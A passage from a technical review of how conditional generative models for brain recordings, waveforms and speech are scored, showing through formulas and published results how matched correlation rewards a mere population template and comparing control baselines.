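Chen, Dobbie and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions*, found the same pattern using a score calculated within each class. With 40 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, ordinary FID rose only from 1.92 to 2.07, but the average FID within each class rose from 10.23 to 30.45. With 80 per cent wrong, the two scores were 5.84 and 79.42.

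Their correction gives every example the same blank label at first. A small added network then predicts the label from the noisy image, and a running average of its predictions gradually replaces the blank. This relies on networks tending to learn the consistent labels before they memorise the wrong ones, so training must stop updating the labels before that memorising begins. The full method, which also adds noise to the labels, brought the within-class FID at 40 per cent back to 10.64, almost the clean value. At 80 per cent, the FID was still 68.39.

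A small amount of label error may be useful. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, trained more than 50 models on images with class labels or captions and corrupted up to 20 per cent of the pairs. Image quality and diversity improved with corruption of up to 7.5 per cent and then tended to decline. For captions, the score for how well images matched their text also improved. This does not necessarily conflict with Peng and Jin's finding that agreement on CIFAR-10 fell to 84.2 per cent when 9 per cent of the labels were wrong. Chen, Han and colleagues generated all their images with guidance weights of 1.5 or more, which may have compensated for a slight weakening of the label's influence.

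### Labels that stand for something else

A generator can learn the wrong meaning for a correct label if attributes occur together in the training data. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data*, removed all blonde women from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and trained a diffusion model on the remaining combinations of hair colour and sex. Agreement between the attributes requested and those recognised by classifiers was 41.33, compared with 96.58 for a model trained on every combination. When asked for blonde women, the model sometimes generated people with beards. Every blond person in its training data was a man, so it had learned to associate "blond" with male features as well as hair colour.

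Their correction assumes that each attribute makes its own contribution to the image. With the noisy image held fixed, write F(c₁, c₂) for the model's output given both attributes, F(c₁) and F(c₂) for its outputs given one, and F(∅) for its output given neither. An added loss penalises the squared size of

[F(c₁, c₂) − F(∅)] − [F(c₁) − F(∅)] − [F(c₂) − F(∅)]

The term is zero when the effect of the pair equals the sum of the separate effects. Agreement rose to 85.43 when the term was included. For a hair-colour classifier trained on the generated images, accuracy on the worst group also rose, from 55.8 to 80.7 per cent, but overall accuracy fell from 90.0 to 84.1 per cent. The researchers assumed how the attributes combine, which lets the method generate a combination that never occurred in the training data. The same assumption would produce a wrong answer where two conditions interact,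 as two drugs may.

If the unwanted combinations are merely rare, reweighting is an alternative. For a label c and a recorded attribute a, such as the scanner, each training example can receive the weight

p(c) / p(c | a)

so that label and attribute become independent in the weighted data. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* uses these weights to fine-tune a finished model, which is cheaper than retraining it. On two artificial datasets, Sakurai and Yamanishi, who developed the method, measured the distance between generated and true data for combinations that were very rare in training. On the harder dataset, fine-tuning reduced the median distance from 4.785 to 3.661, about as far as retraining with the weights did (3.770). On the easier one, where the original model was already fairly accurate, it made almost no difference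 (0.734 and 0.719).

Guidance with a weight of 2 reduced the distance on the harder dataset to 4.080 but more than doubled it on the easier one, to 1.555. Sakurai and Yamanishi attribute the increase to guidance pulling the output towards common examples, and so towards the spurious correlation. Guidance amplifies every difference that the model associates with a label, including differences that come from the scanner.

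Reweighting requires that every combination has some chance of occurring and that the data record every relevant confounder. The first requirement fails if the data contain no blonde women, because reweighting cannot replace missing examples. The second fails if the scanner is a confounder and the data do not record which one was used.

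## Scoring generated data by correlation with real data

Studies that generate brain maps, waveforms and similar signals often report the matched correlation, the Pearson correlation between an output and the real data for the same label. A generator that has learned only the template can score well, and we can use the notation for shared and specific parts to calculate how well.

### What a template scores

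Pearson correlation divides the covariance of two sets of values by the product of their standard deviations. Take two real items with different labels, x_i = m + s_i and x_j = m + s_j, and leave out noise for the moment. Suppose that the specific parts are uncorrelated with m and with each other, and that each has variance V(s). The two items then have only m in common, so their covariance is V(m), and their correlation is

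V(m) / (V(m) + V(s)) = ρ

The template m also has covariance V(m) with any real item, but its own variance is only V(m), because it contains no specific part. Its correlation with a real item is therefore

V(m) / √(V(m) · (V(m) + V(s))) = √ρ

Since ρ lies between 0 and 1, √ρ is larger than ρ, so a template correlates more strongly with each real item than the real items correlate with one another. If real items correlate at 0.8, the template scores 0.89, and if they correlate at 0.5, it scores 0.71. Noise in the real data lowers both correlations but preserves the square-root relation, because it only adds V(e) to V(s).

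Published figures for pulse waveforms agree with this. Ben Ahmed (2026), in *Template Collapse and Information-Theoretic Limits in Camera rPPG Pulse Morphology Restoration*, found that the real waveforms of 27 people correlated with one another at 0.601 on average. The square root of 0.601 is 0.775, and a template that predicted the population mean for everyone scored 0.770. Such close agreement is partly luck, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.601 runs from 0.502 to 0.763, so the template's expected score could be from 0.71 to 0.87.

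A good template does not need much data. Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, divide the brain's response to a story in the same way, into a part that all listeners share, a part peculiar to each person, and noise. They point out that averaging over many people leaves only the shared part. Against a new item, the average of n real items scores

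ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ at 0.601, ten items already give 0.75.

Matched correlation is also a poor measure of partial label use. For the output m + β·s_c it equals

(ρ + β(1 − ρ)) / √(ρ + β²(1 − ρ))

When ρ is 0.8, the correlation is 0.89 for β = 0, 0.98 for β = 0.5 and 1 for β = 1. A generator that reproduces the differences between labels at half their true size (β = 0.5) therefore scores only 0.02 lower than one that reproduces them in full.

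### Why scale and offset do not matter

Pearson correlation does not depend on level or scale because it subtracts from each set of values its mean and divides by its standard deviation. For any constant b and any positive a, r(a·y + b, x) = r(y, x). This is useful when a generator's output and a real recording have different units.

Correlation can also miss some effects of a label. Suppose a higher dose of a drug produces the same pattern of response at twice the strength. A single template correlates perfectly with the real data for both doses, so correlation can't show whether the generator responded to the dose. Squared error can, because it depends on scale.

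### Scores that separate label use from resemblance

In the table, x_c is the real data for label c, y_c is the model's output for label c, x̄ is the average over labels in the training data, K is the number of labels and r is the Pearson correlation. In studies that predict data for individual people, each person counts as a label.

| Score | Formula | Range | Under template collapse | Main blind spot |
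|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched correlation | mean over c of r(y_c, x_c) | −1 to 1 | √ρ | The shared part alone scores well |
| Residual correlation | mean over c of r(y_c − x̄, x_c − x̄) | −1 to 1 | About 0, or undefined | Knowing only a label's group is enough for a positive score |
| Matched minus mismatched correlation | mean over c of r(y_c, x_c), minus mean over all c ≠ k of r(y_c, x_k) | −2 to 2 | 0 | Even a perfect model scores low if the real items are alike |
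| Cross-item correlation | mean over pairs i < j of r(y_i, y_j) | −1/(K − 1) to 1 | 1 | Noise lowers it |
| Condition specificity | share of labels c for which r(y_c, x_c) exceeds every r(y_c, x_k) | 0 to 1 | 1/K | A narrow win counts as much as a wide one |
| Representational similarity (RSA) | correlation, over pairs i < j, of r(y_i, y_j) with r(x_i, x_j) | −1 to 1 | Undefined, or about 0 with some noise | It never compares an output with real data directly |

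Some entries are undefined because a correlation requires both sets of values to vary.

#### Residual correlation

Subtracting the average can greatly change a result. In *SENSA*, Zou, Qing and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts the brain's response to a photograph. They tested it on electroencephalography (EEG), recordings of electrical activity at the scalp, from ten people who saw 200 test images. The correlation between predicted and real responses to the same image was 0.677, but the average training response, which contains no information about the image, scored 0.660. The residual correlation, calculated after subtracting the average, was 0.200. It fell to 0.0004 when they compared the same predictions with responses to the wrong images.

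Models with similar matched correlations can have very different residual correlations. On functional MRI responses to photographs, two earlier generators, SynBrain and Concept2Brain, had matched correlations of 0.823 and 0.817 but residual correlations of 0.356 and 0.110.

Subtracting the overall average does not remove what a group of labels has in common. Jamison, Gu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Krakencoder* that the residual correlation can't establish whether predictions capture individual differences when a population contains clusters. By the square-root result, if a share h of the specific variance lies between groups, a model that returns each group's average has a residual correlation of √h, or 0.71 when h is one half. The groups might be men and women, or people scanned on two machines, so a confounder can produce a high residual correlation.

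Residual correlation also ignores the size of the predicted differences. On a second EEG dataset, the model of Zou and colleagues had a residual correlation of 0.084, but its squared error (0.0856) was slightly higher than that of the average response (0.0835). Write g for the standard deviation of the predicted differences divided by that of the measured ones, and r for their correlation. The squared error, relative to that of predicting the average, is then

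1 + g² − 2gr

This is below 1 only if g is less than 2r. With r at 0.084, the predicted differences must be less than about a sixth the size of the measured ones, which include noise. The model probably got the pattern of the differences partly right but made them too large.

#### Matched minus mismatched correlation

The difference between matched and mismatched correlation is computed on the original data, with nothing subtracted. For Zou and colleagues' model on the first EEG dataset, it was 0.677 − 0.637 = 0.040. The mismatched correlation is lower than the template's 0.660 because a prediction for the wrong image contains specific details that do not fit, so it can't replace a template baseline.

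For the output m + β·s_c without noise, the difference is

β(1 − ρ) / √(ρ + β²(1 − ρ))

Even a model that makes full use of the label produces a difference of only 1 − ρ, which is 0.2 when real items correlate at 0.8. A small difference may therefore reflect real items that are similar to each other, a weak model or both.

*Predicting an individual's functional connectivity from their structural connectome* (Zalesky, Sarwar and colleagues, 2024) compares two predictions that rank in opposite orders on this difference and on the matched correlation. Functional connectivity is how closely the activity of each pair of brain regions rises and falls together, and the structural connectome is the nerve fibres between them. Across 1,000 people, predictions from an earlier neural network correlated at 0.547 with the right person's functional connectivity and at 0.541 with other people's, a tiny but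 statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The group average, which contains no information specific to any individual, had much higher correlations of 0.739 with the right person's and 0.740 with other people's.

Zalesky and colleagues report that the network improved on chance by 9.1 per cent. Their measure of chance was the group average with random noise added, which lowered its correlation to 0.477. The network's matched correlation was much lower than that of the plain average. The evidence that the network predicted anything specific to individuals rests on the difference of 0.006.

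#### Cross-item correlation

Complete template collapse gives a cross-item correlation of 1, so a value near 1 is a warning when real items are less alike. A low value does not by itself show that the model uses its labels. Adding fresh random noise to each copy of a template, with the same variance as the item-specific parts of the real data, lowers the cross-item correlation from 1 to ρ, the value for real items, and the matched correlation from √ρ to ρ. The outputs still do not depend on the label. More noise would lower both values further, so it can produce a cross-item correlation below the 0.601 of real waveforms, which Ben Ahmed writes is impossible without individual information in the input.

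For example, the training loss for the functional connectivity network included a term that matched the average correlation between predictions for different people to the average correlation between real people's data. Zalesky and colleagues report that Smolders and colleagues objected to this, showing that adding enough noise to the group average produces a similar amount of variation between people. Jamison and colleagues retrained the network and found that it identified people only slightly better than chance. They concluded that the added term had apparently made the predictions differ more from one another without making them more similar to the right people's data.

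Comparing whole populations has the same limit. *A Deep Generative Model for Resting-State EEG Synthesis and Transferable Representation Learning* (Farahzadi, Ansarinia and Kekecs, 2025) evaluates generated EEG at three levels: the group average, the variation between people, and the match between each generated recording and the real recording of the same person. Only the third level tests whether the generator gave each person the right features.

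#### Condition specificity

Condition specificity is the share of outputs that are closest to the real data of their own label. With K labels, noise can't reliably raise it above 1/K. But it records only which label is closest, not by how much, so with enough data it can detect a very weak effect. Jamison and colleagues' Krakencoder model translates between structural and functional connectivity. When it predicted functional connectivity from structural, its residual correlation averaged only 0.09, but its average rank was 0.82. Average rank, a softer version of specificity, is the share of other people whose match is worse than the right person's, and chance is 0.5. A weak correlation can identify people fairly well when it extends over thousands of connections.

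Specificity can also be low even when the outputs contain the right differences. Some real items are closer to the template than others, and outputs that use the label weakly tend to correlate best with those items. Suppose m has a variance of 4, the requested label's specific part s_c has a variance of 1, and another label's specific part has a variance of 0.5. The output m + β·s_c then correlates more strongly with the other label's data than with its own label's data until β exceeds about 0.22.

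Zalesky and colleagues pair predictions with real data one to one, choosing the set of pairs with the highest total correlation, so that no real item can be matched to many predictions. In groups of up to 20 people, the functional connectivity network matched about 10 per cent more people correctly than expected by chance, but the advantage disappeared in much larger groups. Any score of this kind depends on the number of candidates, K, so a report should give it.

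#### Representational similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether labels with similar real data also have similar outputs. It computes the correlation between every pair of outputs and between every pair of real items, then correlates the two lists of results.

RSA can miss gross errors. If a generator returned m − s_c for every label, reversing every specific difference, each pair of outputs would be as similar as the matching pair of real items, so RSA would be 1 even though the residual correlation would be −1. RSA can also fail to show that a generator uses its labels only weakly. If the specific parts are of equal size and there is no noise, a generator that returns m + β·s_c has an RSA of 1 for any β above 0.

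A low RSA can be misleading too. Smolders and colleagues found almost no relation between the similarities among predicted people and those among real people, and took this as a sign that the predictions were not individual. Zalesky and colleagues answer with a geometric example. Suppose three real people are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and their predictions are the corners of a slightly smaller triangle with the same centre. Each prediction is closer to its own person than the centre, the average of the three people, is. But the distances between the real people are all equal, so the predicted distances have no variation to correlate with. RSA works best when some pairs of labels are clearly more alike than others.

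#### Correlating across labels

Another way to remove the template is to correlate across labels instead of across the points of one output. For each electrode and moment, Zou and colleagues correlated predicted with measured values over the 200 images, which removes any value common to all images. Between 100 and 500 milliseconds after the image appeared, the average correlation was 0.156 for their model, 0.105 for Concept2Brain and 0.008 for SynBrain.

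If the label is a number, one can estimate it from each output and correlate the estimates with the requested values. Alhjori, Alharbi and Alowidi (2026), in *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Controllable Palpebral Conjunctiva Image Generation Toward Hemoglobin Assessment*, generated photographs of the inner eyelid for a requested haemoglobin level. A network trained on real photographs then estimated the level from each generated one, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.910 with the requested levels. A generator that always produced the same image could not achieve this. However, this generator started from a real photograph and changed it very little, with a structural similarity of 0.967, where 1 means identical. If the person in the source photograph already had about the requested level, part of the agreement came from the source. The study reports no test in which the source and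 the requested level disagreed.

### The noise ceiling

A score of 0.2 may be poor or excellent, depending on how noisy the real data are. The noise ceiling, the score that a repeated real measurement gets against the first one, gives a point of comparison. If two measurements share m + s_c and differ only in their noise, their correlation is

q = (V(m) + V(s)) / (V(m) + V(s) + V(e))

"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading name, because a perfect prediction of m + s_c would score higher than q. Such a prediction contains no noise of its own, so its correlation with a real measurement is √q.

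The template also contains no noise, and it too can exceed the ceiling. *From Connectomic to Task-evoked Fingerprints* (2020), a study that predicts individual brain maps, uses the correlation with the group average as a lower bound and a repeat scan as an effective upper bound. Suppose m accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in a measurement, the specific part for 5 per cent and noise for 15 per cent. A repeat scan then scores 0.85, the group average 0.89 and a perfect prediction 0.92, so the lower bound exceeds the upper one. In real connectivity data, Jamison and colleagues found that the population mean had a higher matched correlation than a second scan of the same person, but was at zero or chance on their other scores.

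Each score therefore needs its own ceiling. In the same example, the residual correlation of a repeat scan is V(s) / (V(s) + V(e)), or only 0.25. In Jamison and colleagues' data, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, depending on how they computed the connectivity. When Krakencoder compressed and reconstructed the same kind of connectivity, its residual correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.74. The low end of that range is nearly as good as a second scan.

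A repeat measurement may also understate what is predictable. Nastase and colleagues note that people get used to a stimulus, so they respond differently the second time.

If there are no repeat recordings from the same person, recordings from other people can be used instead. *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension* describes correlating each listener's brain activity with the average of everyone else who heard the same story. This gives higher values than correlating pairs of listeners, as the square-root result predicts. In large samples, the correlation with the average estimates the ceiling for a model that predicts responses across people. The average over listeners is close to the best possible output when the label is the story, but it is the template when the label is the person.

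### A diffusion transformer for task fMRI

Seo, Park and colleagues (2025) report three of these scores for one generator in *Scalable Diffusion Transformer for Conditional 4D fMRI Synthesis*. They trained a diffusion model on functional MRI recordings of 975 people from the Human Connectome Project and kept recordings of the other 108 for validation and testing. Each of the model's seven labels stands for one condition of a different task, such as listening to a story, moving the right hand or losing in a gambling game. Given a label, the model generates about 18 seconds of whole-brain activity.

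To test it, the researchers generated 100 samples for each label. They used a general linear model, a form of regression, to estimate how strongly each point in the brain responded to the task, and combined the samples into one map per label. They made the real maps the same way, using data from people kept out of training. The correlation between generated and real maps reached 0.83, and RSA reached 0.98. Condition specificity was perfect for models with at least 340 million parameters. All three scores were better than those of the only baseline, a diffusion model with an older network design, the U-Net.

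The perfect specificity rules out full template collapse, because if all seven generated maps were the same, all would be closest to the same real map and specificity would be one in seven. It does not rule out weak label use. Each map combines 100 samples, which removes much of the variation between samples. A generator that followed the label in 40 per cent of its samples and chose a label at random in the rest would have an average output of m + 0.4·s_c, which could be enough to identify all seven labels. The scores therefore describe the average response to a task and are weak evidence of whether any single generated recording fits its label.

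The 0.83 is harder to interpret because Seo and colleagues did not report the score of an average map. With only seven labels, the average contains a seventh of the map against which it is scored, and this raises its correlation. If the real maps correlate with one another at r on average and have equal variance, the average of K maps scores

√((1 + (K − 1)·r) / K)

The average of seven uncorrelated maps would still score 0.38. For the average to score 0.83, the real maps would have to correlate with one another at about 0.64. Whether task maps are that similar depends on the tasks and the processing, and can't be determined from the published scores. In the same collection of scans, PINC-Flow's output without a task description correlated at 0.435 with the maps of single events, so an average map could well have a substantial score here too.

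Seo and colleagues also tested two ways of feeding the label into the network. Both use the label to adjust the scale and offset of the network's internal signals. The full version adds cross-attention, which connects each part of the recording directly to the label's representation. Other comparisons varied the network's design while keeping its size nearly constant.

| Version | Parameters (millions) | Map correlation | Labels identified | RSA |
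|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without cross-attention | 110.5 | 0.507 | 5 of 7 | 0.900 |
| With cross-attention | 151.5 | 0.627 | 4 of 7 | 0.921 |
| Convolutional layers only | 235.0 | 0.629 | 5 of 7 | 0.920 |
| Transformer layers only | 238.0 | 0.673 | 5 of 7 | 0.945 |
| Both kinds of layer | 236.5 | 0.701 | 6 of 7 | 0.953 |

Adding cross-attention raised the map correlation by 0.12, but the number of labels identified fell from five to four. The researchers conclude that strong conditioning is necessary to capture subtle task-specific activity. The map correlation can't establish this, because a more accurate version of the shared pattern would also raise it. The version with cross-attention is also 37 per cent larger, and the study's results show map correlation rising with size. Even if the average correlation between real maps were as low as 0.29, the plain average of those maps would match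 the score of 0.627.

The lost label is only weak evidence that cross-attention made the model use its labels less. One label out of seven changes specificity by 14 percentage points, and a near tie between two real maps could account for it. The study gives one result per version, so the effect of retraining is unknown, and RSA rose slightly when specificity fell. The results do show that map correlation can improve without better identification, and that RSA can reach 0.92 when three of seven generated maps are closest to the wrong task.

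Seo and colleagues had to correlate each of the seven generated maps with each of the seven real ones to compute specificity. Those 49 correlations would give the difference between the matched and mismatched correlations for every label, and would show whether the lost label was a near tie or a clear error.

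## Constant-label controls and averages computed without a model

A matched correlation is hard to judge without knowing what correlation the same data would give without the label. To estimate this baseline, researchers can give a trained model the same label for every sample, retrain it with all labels equal, train it on a single label's data, or use the null label of a guided diffusion model. They can also score a plain average of the training data, which requires no model.

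These controls have different expected scores. The formulas in the table assume noise-free data and outputs averaged over many random draws. If a control uses one particular label, its formula applies to real data with any other label.

| Control | Expected correlation | What it measures | Cost | Main pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label for every sample | ρ / √(ρ + β²(1 − ρ)) | The effect of a wrong label on this model | Generation only | The result depends on the label chosen |
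| Retraining with all labels equal | √ρ | What the same network learns without labels | One full training run | Retraining can change the score by itself |
| Training on one label's data | ρ | How alike the labels' real data are | One small training run per label | Little training data |
| Null label | √ρ | What the finished model produces without a label | Generation only | The model may have learned the null label badly |
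| Average of the training data | √ρ | The score of the shared part alone | Almost none | Test data may leak into the average |

The score also depends on how many draws are averaged. A model without labels generates examples of every class at random, so a single output scores about ρ, like a real example with the wrong label. The average of many outputs approaches the template, so its score approaches √ρ. With ρ at 0.8, the expected score is 0.80 for one draw, 0.88 for ten and 0.89 for very many. The full model and its control should therefore use the same number of draws.

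### One label for every sample

Giving a trained model the same label every time is quick, but it does not produce a template baseline. If ρ is 0.8, a model that uses its labels fully scores 1 with the right labels and 0.8 with a wrong one, while a template scores 0.89. The constant-label output scores lower than the template because it contains details that belong to another label. The drop of 0.2 shows that the model responds to its label, but it overstates the 0.11 advantage of having the label over having none.

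The constant label is correct for some of the test items. With two equally common labels, it is correct for half of them. If one label covers 70 per cent of the items, using it as the constant changes the label on only the other 30 per cent, which makes the test weak. The items for which the constant label is correct are best scored separately.

The choice of constant label can change the score considerably. Suppose the shared part has a variance of 4 and most labels have a specific part with a variance of 1. A constant label whose specific part has a variance of 0.25 scores 0.87 on the other labels, because its output is close to the template. One whose specific part has a variance of 4 scores 0.63. A test with a single constant label could therefore make the same model appear to barely use its labels or to depend on them heavily.

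The remedy is to repeat the control with every label in turn. This gives the correlation of each label's output with each label's real data, and the average over the whole grid is

(1/K) · matched correlation + ((K − 1)/K) · mismatched correlation

The average fall is therefore (K − 1)/K times the difference between the matched and mismatched correlations. With many labels, the two are almost equal. The whole grid is worth printing if the model has few labels.

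The constant should be a label that the model has learned. An unused class number has an untrained internal representation, so the network may return abnormal data, and a low score would then reflect that untrained representation rather than the loss of label information. A vector of zeros may also be unsuitable, because the model may have learned a meaning for it. In the magnetoencephalography generator of Csaky and colleagues, the label's representation is zero whenever no picture is on the screen, so zeros throughout would mean "no picture" rather than "unknown picture".

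Replacing a richer condition with random noise carries the same risk. *Rest2Visual* (2025) describes a model that predicts a person's brain activity while viewing an image, using the image and a scan of the same person at rest. When its developers replaced the image with noise, the predicted maps kept a structured pattern and still scored relatively high. The developers attribute this to features that most visual responses share, such as activity in the early visual cortex. When they replaced the resting scan instead, the maps became incoherent and the scores fell sharply.

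The high score without the image is the more informative result because it shows that scoring well on this measure requires little information about the image, even if the noise disturbed the network. The score may have fallen without the resting scan because the network lost information about the person, or because it performed poorly on an input unlike anything in its training. Using a resting scan from a different person would help to distinguish these explanations.

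### Retraining without the differences between labels

Retraining the model with all labels equal avoids giving it unfamiliar inputs, but requires a full training run. Csaky and colleagues did this in their single-label test, and the correlation fell from 74 to 56 per cent. *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) describes the same experiment as a test of whether the model "cheats by learning an average evoked response".

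The single-label control removes the picture's identity but keeps its timing, because the label was active only while a picture was shown. This timing is useful, since the full model also generated suitable responses when the label was active for 0.2 or 0.8 seconds, although it had trained only on pictures shown for half a second. A separate version removed the label's representation altogether, so it had neither identity nor timing. Its generated signals had noisier frequency spectra and lacked the 20 Hz peak found in the full model's output.

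The fall to 56 per cent is hard to interpret. Elsewhere in the study, Csaky and colleagues compare responses averaged over all trials, and therefore over all pictures, which largely cancels the parts specific to each picture. If they used the same measure here, a model that had learned the shared response perfectly would score about as well as one that had also learned the individual pictures. The fall would then mean that the single-label model reproduced the shared response less accurately. This might be a side effect of retraining, which the study tried on one person's data.

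The researchers also observe that the retrained models typically failed to produce distinct responses for different pictures. The single-label model could not have done so, because every picture had the same label. In the earlier test, a classifier trained on generated trials identified real pictures slightly better than chance, which is more direct evidence that the outputs contain information about the picture.

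Training a model on only one label's data shows how high a perfect output for the wrong label would score. If the model learns label k perfectly, it returns m + s_k and scores ρ on the other labels, as a real example of label k would. However, there may not be enough data per label to do this. Csaky and colleagues had 22 training trials per picture, far too few to train a network of this kind from scratch. Averaging those trials and scoring the average against the other pictures gives much the same information without a network.

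### The null label of a guided model

A diffusion or flow model trained for classifier-free guidance can generate without a label when the guidance weight is set to 0. This control needs no retraining, because the model saw the null label during training.

A model's output for the null label may be poorly learned. *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the null label typically accounts for only 5 to 20 per cent of the training examples. The problem is worse when data are limited or when developers fine-tune a model several times. The study found that the original model's output for the null label was generally much better than the fine-tuned model's. Using the original model's output for the null-label term in the guidance formula significantly improved the images generated with a condition.

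A low score at weight 0 may therefore reflect bad output in general rather than the missing label. One check is to average many null-label outputs and compare the result with the training data's mean, which a well-trained model should approximately reproduce.

Wei and Pearson (2026), in *Flow Matching for Count Data*, scored a generator at three guidance weights. The data were spike counts from 62 nerve cells in and near a rat's hippocampus, recorded as it ran along a track. The condition was the rat's position and direction of travel. Some of the cells fire mainly at particular places. "Place contrast" is a cell's highest mean count at any position minus its median count over positions, divided by its mean. The covariance error measures how far the model is from reproducing the way cells vary together at a given position. For comparison, they trained a simpler regression network that also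 received the position but could represent only limited joint variation.

| Model | Error in mean count | Place contrast | Covariance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance weight 0 | 0.070 | 0.109 | 0.451 |
| Guidance weight 1 | 0.026 | 3.209 | 0.344 |
| Guidance weight 2 | 0.061 | 4.521 | 0.451 |
| Regression network | 0.027 | 3.134 | 0.564 |

Without the condition, the preference for particular places almost disappeared, so the generator clearly uses the rat's position. But even without the condition, the generator had a lower covariance error than the regression network, which received the position, so a comparison based only on covariance would have ranked the generator higher.

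The errors also can't be used to distinguish a model that ignores its condition from one that exaggerates it, though place contrast can. Under guidance, the average output is roughly m + wβ·s_c, so its squared error is (1 − wβ)²·V(s). If β is 1, this error is the same at weights 0 and 2. The measured errors in the mean count were similar at these weights (0.070 and 0.061), and the covariance errors were equal.

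On a second dataset, of responses to odours, Wei and Pearson used cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but does not subtract the mean first. It was 0.407 at weight 0, 0.760 at weight 1 and 0.792 at weight 2. Weight 2 scored highest even though it inflated the spike counts most, by 43 per cent on average, because cosine similarity ignores scale. The total count varied much more between training runs at weight 0 than at weight 1, with standard deviations of 0.43 and 0.08 relative to the real count. This is consistent with the network having learned the null label less reliably.

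### Averages of the training data

A plain average takes the least compute of any control and is often the hardest to beat. For squared error, the best constant prediction is the mean of the training examples. For correlation, it is the mean after standardizing each example to the same average and variance, since otherwise the examples with the largest values dominate the mean.

The average must come from the training data alone, because including a test item raises that item's score. When the test concerns new people, the average has to exclude every recording of the person being predicted.

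A control should use the same additional information as the model. Zou and colleagues, whose model predicts brain responses to photographs, studied how to adapt it to a new person. With no data from that person, the residual correlation on their first EEG dataset was 0.0374. With 400 of the person's responses but not the images that caused them, it was 0.0865, and with both it was 0.1091. About two thirds of the improvement therefore required no knowledge of which image belonged to which response. Comparing only the adapted model with the original would wrongly attribute the whole improvement to the pairing of images with responses.

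### Speech from MRI of the tongue

*Evaluating Cine and Tagged MRI-to-Speech Synthesis with Complementary Metrics and MRI-Free Controls* (Vrancic, Xing and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough use of such averages. The study predicted the sound of an utterance from magnetic resonance images of the speaker's tongue. Earlier studies had reported correlations of 0.665 to 0.820 between predicted and recorded sound. Researchers had taken such scores as a measure of how much of the sound the tongue's motion determines, but no one had calculated what a prediction without images would score.

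Of the 44 speakers, 18 had undergone this surgery. Each speaker said "a souk", "a geese" or, in 36 cases, both, in time with a metronome. The researchers excluded one badly trimmed recording of each utterance from the test, which left 37 recordings of "a souk" and 41 of "a geese". They represented each recording as a spectrogram, which gives the strength of the sound, on a logarithmic scale, in 64 frequency bands at each moment.

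The researchers gave the same network design four different inputs: cine MRI, tagged MRI in one orientation, tagged MRI in two orientations, and all three films together. Cine MRI films the tongue and throat, and tagged MRI marks the tissue so that its internal deformation becomes visible. For each input, they used leave-one-subject-out testing, in which each speaker is tested with a new network trained on all the others.

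#### Two predictions without images

The main control was a template. Write Y_i for the spectrogram of training speaker i, n for the number of training speakers and R_T for an operation that stretches or compresses a spectrogram to T time steps. If the recording to be predicted has T_h steps and the training recordings have a median length of T̄, the template is

B = R_{T_h}( (1/n) · Σ_i R_{T̄}(Y_i) )

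The average describes how a typical speaker says the utterance. The only information it uses about the new speaker is the length of the recording, which the networks also received.

The simpler control averages each training spectrogram over time, then averages over speakers, and repeats the resulting spectrum at every time step. This static baseline has the typical balance of low and high frequencies but no timing, so it would sound like an unchanging noise. It can still score well because all speakers share a strong, steady spectral tilt, and the correlation covers frequency and time together.

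The table gives the correlation and ESTOI, a measure of intelligibility, for both utterances. Higher is better in every column. The researchers did not compute ESTOI for the static baseline.

| Prediction | Correlation, "a souk" | Correlation, "a geese" | ESTOI, "a souk" | ESTOI, "a geese" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cine MRI | 0.739 | 0.626 | 0.117 | 0.068 |
| Tagged MRI, one orientation | 0.728 | 0.601 | 0.129 | 0.110 |
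| Tagged MRI, two orientations | 0.705 | 0.586 | 0.112 | 0.104 |
| Cine and tagged MRI together | 0.710 | 0.593 | 0.109 | 0.082 |
| Template, no MRI | 0.745 | 0.664 | 0.147 | 0.163 |
| Static baseline, no MRI | 0.663 | 0.574 | – | – |

No network beat the template on any of these scores or on a third measure, spectral distance. The network's correlation was significantly worse in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was cine MRI on "a souk" (p = 0.36), but that network was also significantly worse when the researchers retrained it on different hardware (p = 0.021).

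The static baseline, a single unchanging spectrum, reached 87 to 89 per cent of the template's correlation. All four networks significantly beat it on "a souk", but only the cine MRI network did on "a geese". The other three received a film of the tongue in motion but were not clearly better than the baseline on that phrase.

#### Possible excuses for the networks

A weak network might explain the result, so Vrancic and colleagues added a component that compares different moments of the film, tried other ways of encoding position within the image, and changed the training objective to suit the correlation score. The added component significantly improved the predictions for "a geese", but the network still scored below the template on both utterances. Across twelve training runs per utterance, the average correlation never exceeded the template's, though the researchers acknowledge that a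 stronger design might exceed it.

Timing is a more serious problem, because the researchers had cut the audio by hand and it was not synchronised with the scanner. Compared with landmarks placed by experts, the alignment between film and sound was off by a median of 83 milliseconds for "a souk" and 120 for "a geese", or two to three frames of the film. This error favours the template, which needs only the beginning and end of the utterance. The error does not affect the static baseline, which has no timing, but it may have kept the networks from beating that baseline by more.

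In principle, a model could probably have scored higher than the template. By the square-root result, a template score of 0.745 implies that the recordings correlate with one another at about 0.55, so almost half of their variance comes from individual differences or noise. A second recording of each speaker would show how much of that variance a model could possibly predict.

#### Resemblance to the template

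The researchers also compared the predictions with the template directly, using seven recordings. The predictions correlated with the template at 0.94 on average and with the correct recording at only 0.67. This looks like proof of template collapse, but Vrancic and colleagues caution that any prediction shrunk towards the average behaves in this way, even one that contains correct details about the speaker. For a noise-free output m + β·s_c, the correlation with the template is higher than the correlation with the real data whenever

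β < √ρ / (1 + √ρ)

When ρ is 0.8, the limit is 0.47, so a generator could reproduce individual differences at almost half their true size and its output could still resemble the template more than the person.

They therefore constructed a matched reference for each prediction:

αY + (1 − α)B

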